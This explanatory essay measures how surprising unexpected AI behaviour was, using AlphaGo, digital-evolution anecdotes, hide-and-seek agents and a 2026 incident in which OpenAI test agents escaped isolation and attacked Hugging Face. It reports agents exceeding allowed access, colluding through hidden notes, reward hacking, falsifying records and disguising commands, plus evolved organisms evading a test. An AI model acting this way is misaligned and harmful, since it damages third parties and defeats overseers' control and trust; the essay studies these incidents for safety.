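In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. If Google rounded the probability to the nearest power of ten, the surprisal could be from 11.6 to 14.9 bits.

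Google says only that the figure is based on "our data". It probably comes from a network like the one in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which was trained to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions on KGS, an online Go server. If so, the 13.3 bits measure how unexpected the move was to an observer who expects AlphaGo to play like the experts on KGS.

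After training a network to imitate people, DeepMind's designers trained it further to win games against earlier versions of itself, rather than to match human moves. They therefore had good reason to expect some moves that people would avoid, although they couldn't have said which.

The probability of move 37 is also less extreme than it looks. Silver and colleagues put a typical game at about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices each time. If all but a few obvious choices were as improbable as move 37, a human player would have up to a 2.5 per cent chance of making one of the improbable moves each turn, and could make one or two in an ordinary game. The true rate may be much lower, but nobody can work it out from the probability of one move. Google also picked move 37 from the roughly 750 moves that a five-game match would contain.

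As in Yudkowsky's chess example, the surprisal of a single move doesn't show whether it was brilliant or a blunder. It also doesn't show which side the move helped, since Google gave the same probability of 1 in 10,000 to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat.

Google does say that the result of the match surprised its own team. It gives no probability, but invented ones show the likely scale. A designer who thought each game an independent even chance would have given AlphaGo a probability of 0.1875 of winning at least four games, a surprisal of 2.4 bits. At a 30 per cent chance per game, the surprisal would be 5.0 bits. Both are far below 13.3 bits, although the match result is the surprise the designers actually reported.

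Neither surprise did any harm, because AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, and the worst a strange move could do was lose it the game. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) presented move 37 as the creative play that demonstrated AI's potential.

### Digital evolution

Most accounts do not quantify how surprising the behaviour was. The largest collection comes from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes and keeps those that score best on a measure the researchers chose. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories of unexpected results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, calling them a "greatest hits" collection.

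Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to have a gait ready for any injury. Their program searched for the fastest simulated gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot ever touched the ground, and the team thought walking that way was impossible. The program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

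The designers' list included this outcome, since the grid of combinations had a cell for it. The surprisal was infinite if "impossible" meant a probability of zero, and 9.97 bits if it meant one in 1,000. The list recorded only feet, so the team could see that the cell had been filled but had to watch a video to learn how.

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. This design shows that he expected copying rates to stay level. They did at first, then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

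Ofria changed the inputs to match the organisms' normal environment, but copying rates kept rising. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now performed them only part of the time, which let some of these organisms pass the test by chance. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors while the experiment ran. The first rise should have made him less confident in the test, so the second probably surprised him less, but he gave no probabilities from which to calculate the difference.

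In other cases the designers apparently hadn't listed the outcome as a possibility. In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected progress to take many generations, but almost perfect scores appeared at once. Some candidates applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. Zero force counted as a perfectly gentle stop, although the same software could have killed a pilot on a real carrier. Feldt had forecast only the speed of progress, but seeing that forecast fail was enough to make him suspect the simulator.

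Feldt's result would have fallen under "anything else", but none of the designers in these anecdotes reports having given that entry a probability.

In another anecdote, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, to see whether they would arrive at a well-known solution that steers with small corrections. Many robots instead reached the light by spinning in loops. The researchers later found that a very large share of the possible control settings produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the well-known solution, which needed a delicate balance. A designer who had tried a few hundred random settings beforehand would probably have given spinning a high probability.

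Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a large difference between an outcome and what the experimenter expected, and they believe experimenters are generally well placed to report it. They ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, which can make other people's surprises look foolish. But the same bias affects experimenters' own memories and would make them understate their surprise. Asking researchers for surprising stories has the opposite effect, because they don't submit dull ones and have a reason to embellish good ones.

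The collection is good evidence that such results happen in many laboratories. Lehman and colleagues also say it highlights how common they are, but 32 anecdotes, all about surprises, can't show that without a count of the experiments that went as expected. They explain that before 2018 researchers usually treated such results as nuisances, fixed the bug and published something else. Journals therefore contained too few surprises.

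The harm in these cases was mostly wasted time. The worst damage was probably in an experiment on repairing faulty programs, where one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers. With the files missing, it and all its competitors received perfect test scores.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against one another, rewarding them only for success at the game. The agents went through six successive phases of strategy. For example, agents learned to build shelters from movable boxes, which led their opponents to learn to use ramps to get over obstacles.

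People often cite these agents as an example of surprising AI behaviour, but "emergent" here means that the designers attached no reward to building shelters or using ramps, not that they gave these strategies a low probability. They put boxes and ramps into a game of hide-and-seek, so they had presumably thought of at least some uses for them. The particular sequence of six strategies is much harder to foresee, and a list that recorded only which side won would leave it out.

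The sequence also shows why designers should record conditional forecasts. Suppose they had given shelters a probability of 0.3, and ramps a probability of 0.5 if shelters appeared and 0.05 if they didn't. Shelters would have a surprisal of 1.74 bits, and the ramps that followed only 1 bit. Someone who remembered only the forecast for ramps without shelters would overstate the surprisal of the ramps by more than 3 bits. The agents could affect only a simulation, so no harm followed in this case either.

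### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by using a computer, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used other organisations' accounts without permission. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The company later shut down the research model mainly responsible and rebuilt part of its infrastructure.

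OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a long time, and messages between agents drew them away from what they were supposed to do. But OpenAI also says that reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, is a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier language model. It refers to its own work on reward hacking from a decade earlier, around the time it described the CoastRunners boat.

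The two statements are compatible if they refer to different levels of detail. Suppose a designer gave a probability of 0.9 to some agents cheating on the test and, if that happened, a probability of 0.001 to a joint attack on another company. The cheating has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and the attack adds 9.97 bits. OpenAI's account suggests a similar pattern, in which a familiar fault appeared in a new form, but it gives neither probability.

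The combination's surprisal also depends on the date of the forecast. If each of OpenAI's three conditions had an independent probability of one in 20, their combination would have a surprisal of 13 bits. But OpenAI's report describes similar events in May. Agents in training runs had tasks that depended on files they could not reach, and one left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a file. By 26 May, agents were using such notes to help one another reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. Anyone who knew about these events should have given the combination a much higher probability in July. At a probability of one in five, its surprisal would be 2.3 bits.

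The team that watched the agents in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents would all have had different surprisals for the break-in, because they knew different amounts. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated an alert, traced it to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline and made repairs, but resumed testing on 7 July. It says the leaders did not then appreciate the message board's significance.

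The June decision can at least put an upper limit on the probability that the staff on call gave to a break-in. Suppose they thought a break-in would be 1,000 times as bad as stopping the test. If they weighed the two and let the test continue, they must have put the chance of a break-in below one in 1,000, a surprisal of more than 9.97 bits. If they never considered a break-in, no probability can be inferred from the decision. An investigator would need their notes or messages from that day to tell whether they had considered it.

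Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight. The alerts are dated, so they are better evidence than memory. But to judge how strongly they pointed to a break-in, an investigator would also need to know how many similar alerts had occurred without one.

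While investigating, OpenAI also found that agents had cheated in training in ways it hadn't known about. It had asked one agent to recreate a program without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, so training reinforced the cheating. The task's design implies that OpenAI didn't expect this, but not how unlikely OpenAI thought it was. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs before the incident, so a team that had been counting cases could have projected the trend forward.

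After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises its surroundings while attempting these tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A forecaster using these rates would assign the same behaviour at least 6.64 more bits of surprisal in that setting. If OpenAI had run the test in June, it could have used the measured rate to calculate the surprisal of the July break-in.

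### What outsiders expected

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour for the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation therefore left out the events of May and June, which matter most for deciding what OpenAI should have expected.

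Cotra (2026), one of the three, listed her failed expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several others. The investigators found about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, of which 700 worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. She was also surprised that agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group and tried to falsify records of what they had done.

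Cotra had thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but she concluded that most of them already had a way to get answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer might catch them. If her probability for theft had fallen from 0.9 to 0.05, her Bayesian surprise would be 2.88 bits. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, so OpenAI and Cotra, an outside investigator, apparently hold different hypotheses about the same event.

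Her list is unusually specific, but she wrote it after the investigation and gave no probabilities. It also describes what she thought had already happened rather than what she would have predicted in June. One reader commented that the incident hadn't surprised them and wanted to understand why.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine such incidents in future, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. The researchers could judge much better whether it was unexpected if developers gave them forecasts written before the test.

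### Hazards that developers announced in advance

Developers have named some of the most serious hazards beforehand. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023. A model at this level can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems from start to finish when given only a general goal, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

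OpenAI had therefore named Critical capability as a possibility before Astra reached it. But the August statement is too vague to calculate a surprisal from, because "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5 per cent or 60 per cent. The September finding would have a surprisal of 4.32 bits in the first case and 0.74 bits in the second. The phrase also commits the company to very little, since it would have been just as true if Astra had not reached Critical capability.

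An early warning to the public also doesn't prove that the developers were unsurprised. OpenAI said it had reached its August conclusion the night before, after several days of tests that showed significant advances. In July, its staff may have considered those advances unlikely. A score of their surprise would require the forecast they held before the tests, which may have been quite different from the one they published afterwards.

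OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky behaviour. The company had taken similar steps in June 2025, when its models were approaching its "High" level for biology. If Astra causes no harm, the warning may still have been right, because the precautions may have prevented it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The incident was unexpected and had already done damage. The evidence about Astra concerned a hazard that OpenAI had described years earlier and that probably had greater potential for damage. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

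### The cases together

This table groups the cases by what is known of the designers' expectations and by the harm that followed.

| | No reported harm | Harm to the designers' own work | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | Astra's cyber capability | | |
| Thought impossible or ruled out | Elbow-walking robot | Ofria's organisms | |
| Unexpected, with no recorded probability | AlphaGo's match win; aircraft brakes; spinning robots | Deleted answer files; copied software | Hugging Face incident |
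| Expectations not stated | Hide-and-seek strategies | | |
| Scored only for other observers | Move 37 (13.3 bits) | | |

The table gives a number for how unexpected the behaviour was in only one case, which did no harm, and not in the only case that harmed others. We can't conclude from the table that this is typical, because it includes only cases that somebody found interesting. Move 37 became famous because it was unexpected, while Astra's capability made news because it was dangerous.

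Publishing cases because they are surprising or harmful can make the two properties look related when they aren't. Suppose that, of 10,000 test runs, 10 per cent are surprising and 10 per cent are harmful, independently of each other. Then 100 runs will be both, 900 will be only surprising and 900 will be only harmful. If developers publish every run that is surprising or harmful, 10 per cent of the surprising cases they publish will be harmful, compared with 100 per cent of the unsurprising ones. A reader who saw only the published cases would conclude that surprising behaviour is much safer than expected behaviour.

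Companies may also keep harmful cases private, which would bias the table in the opposite direction. The Hugging Face incident became public partly because the victim disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard of it.

The empty cells are no more informative. Nothing appears under both "named in advance" and "harm to others", but a collection of surprises wouldn't normally include harm from a danger that everyone had predicted.

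To estimate how often surprising behaviour occurs, or how often it does harm, researchers also need to count the uneventful runs. Developers have much of this information. OpenAI examined millions of past training and test runs after the incident, and Cotra reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts her team studied contained commands disguised as other commands. That rate covers one group of agents in the week when the misconduct peaked, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's models in general.
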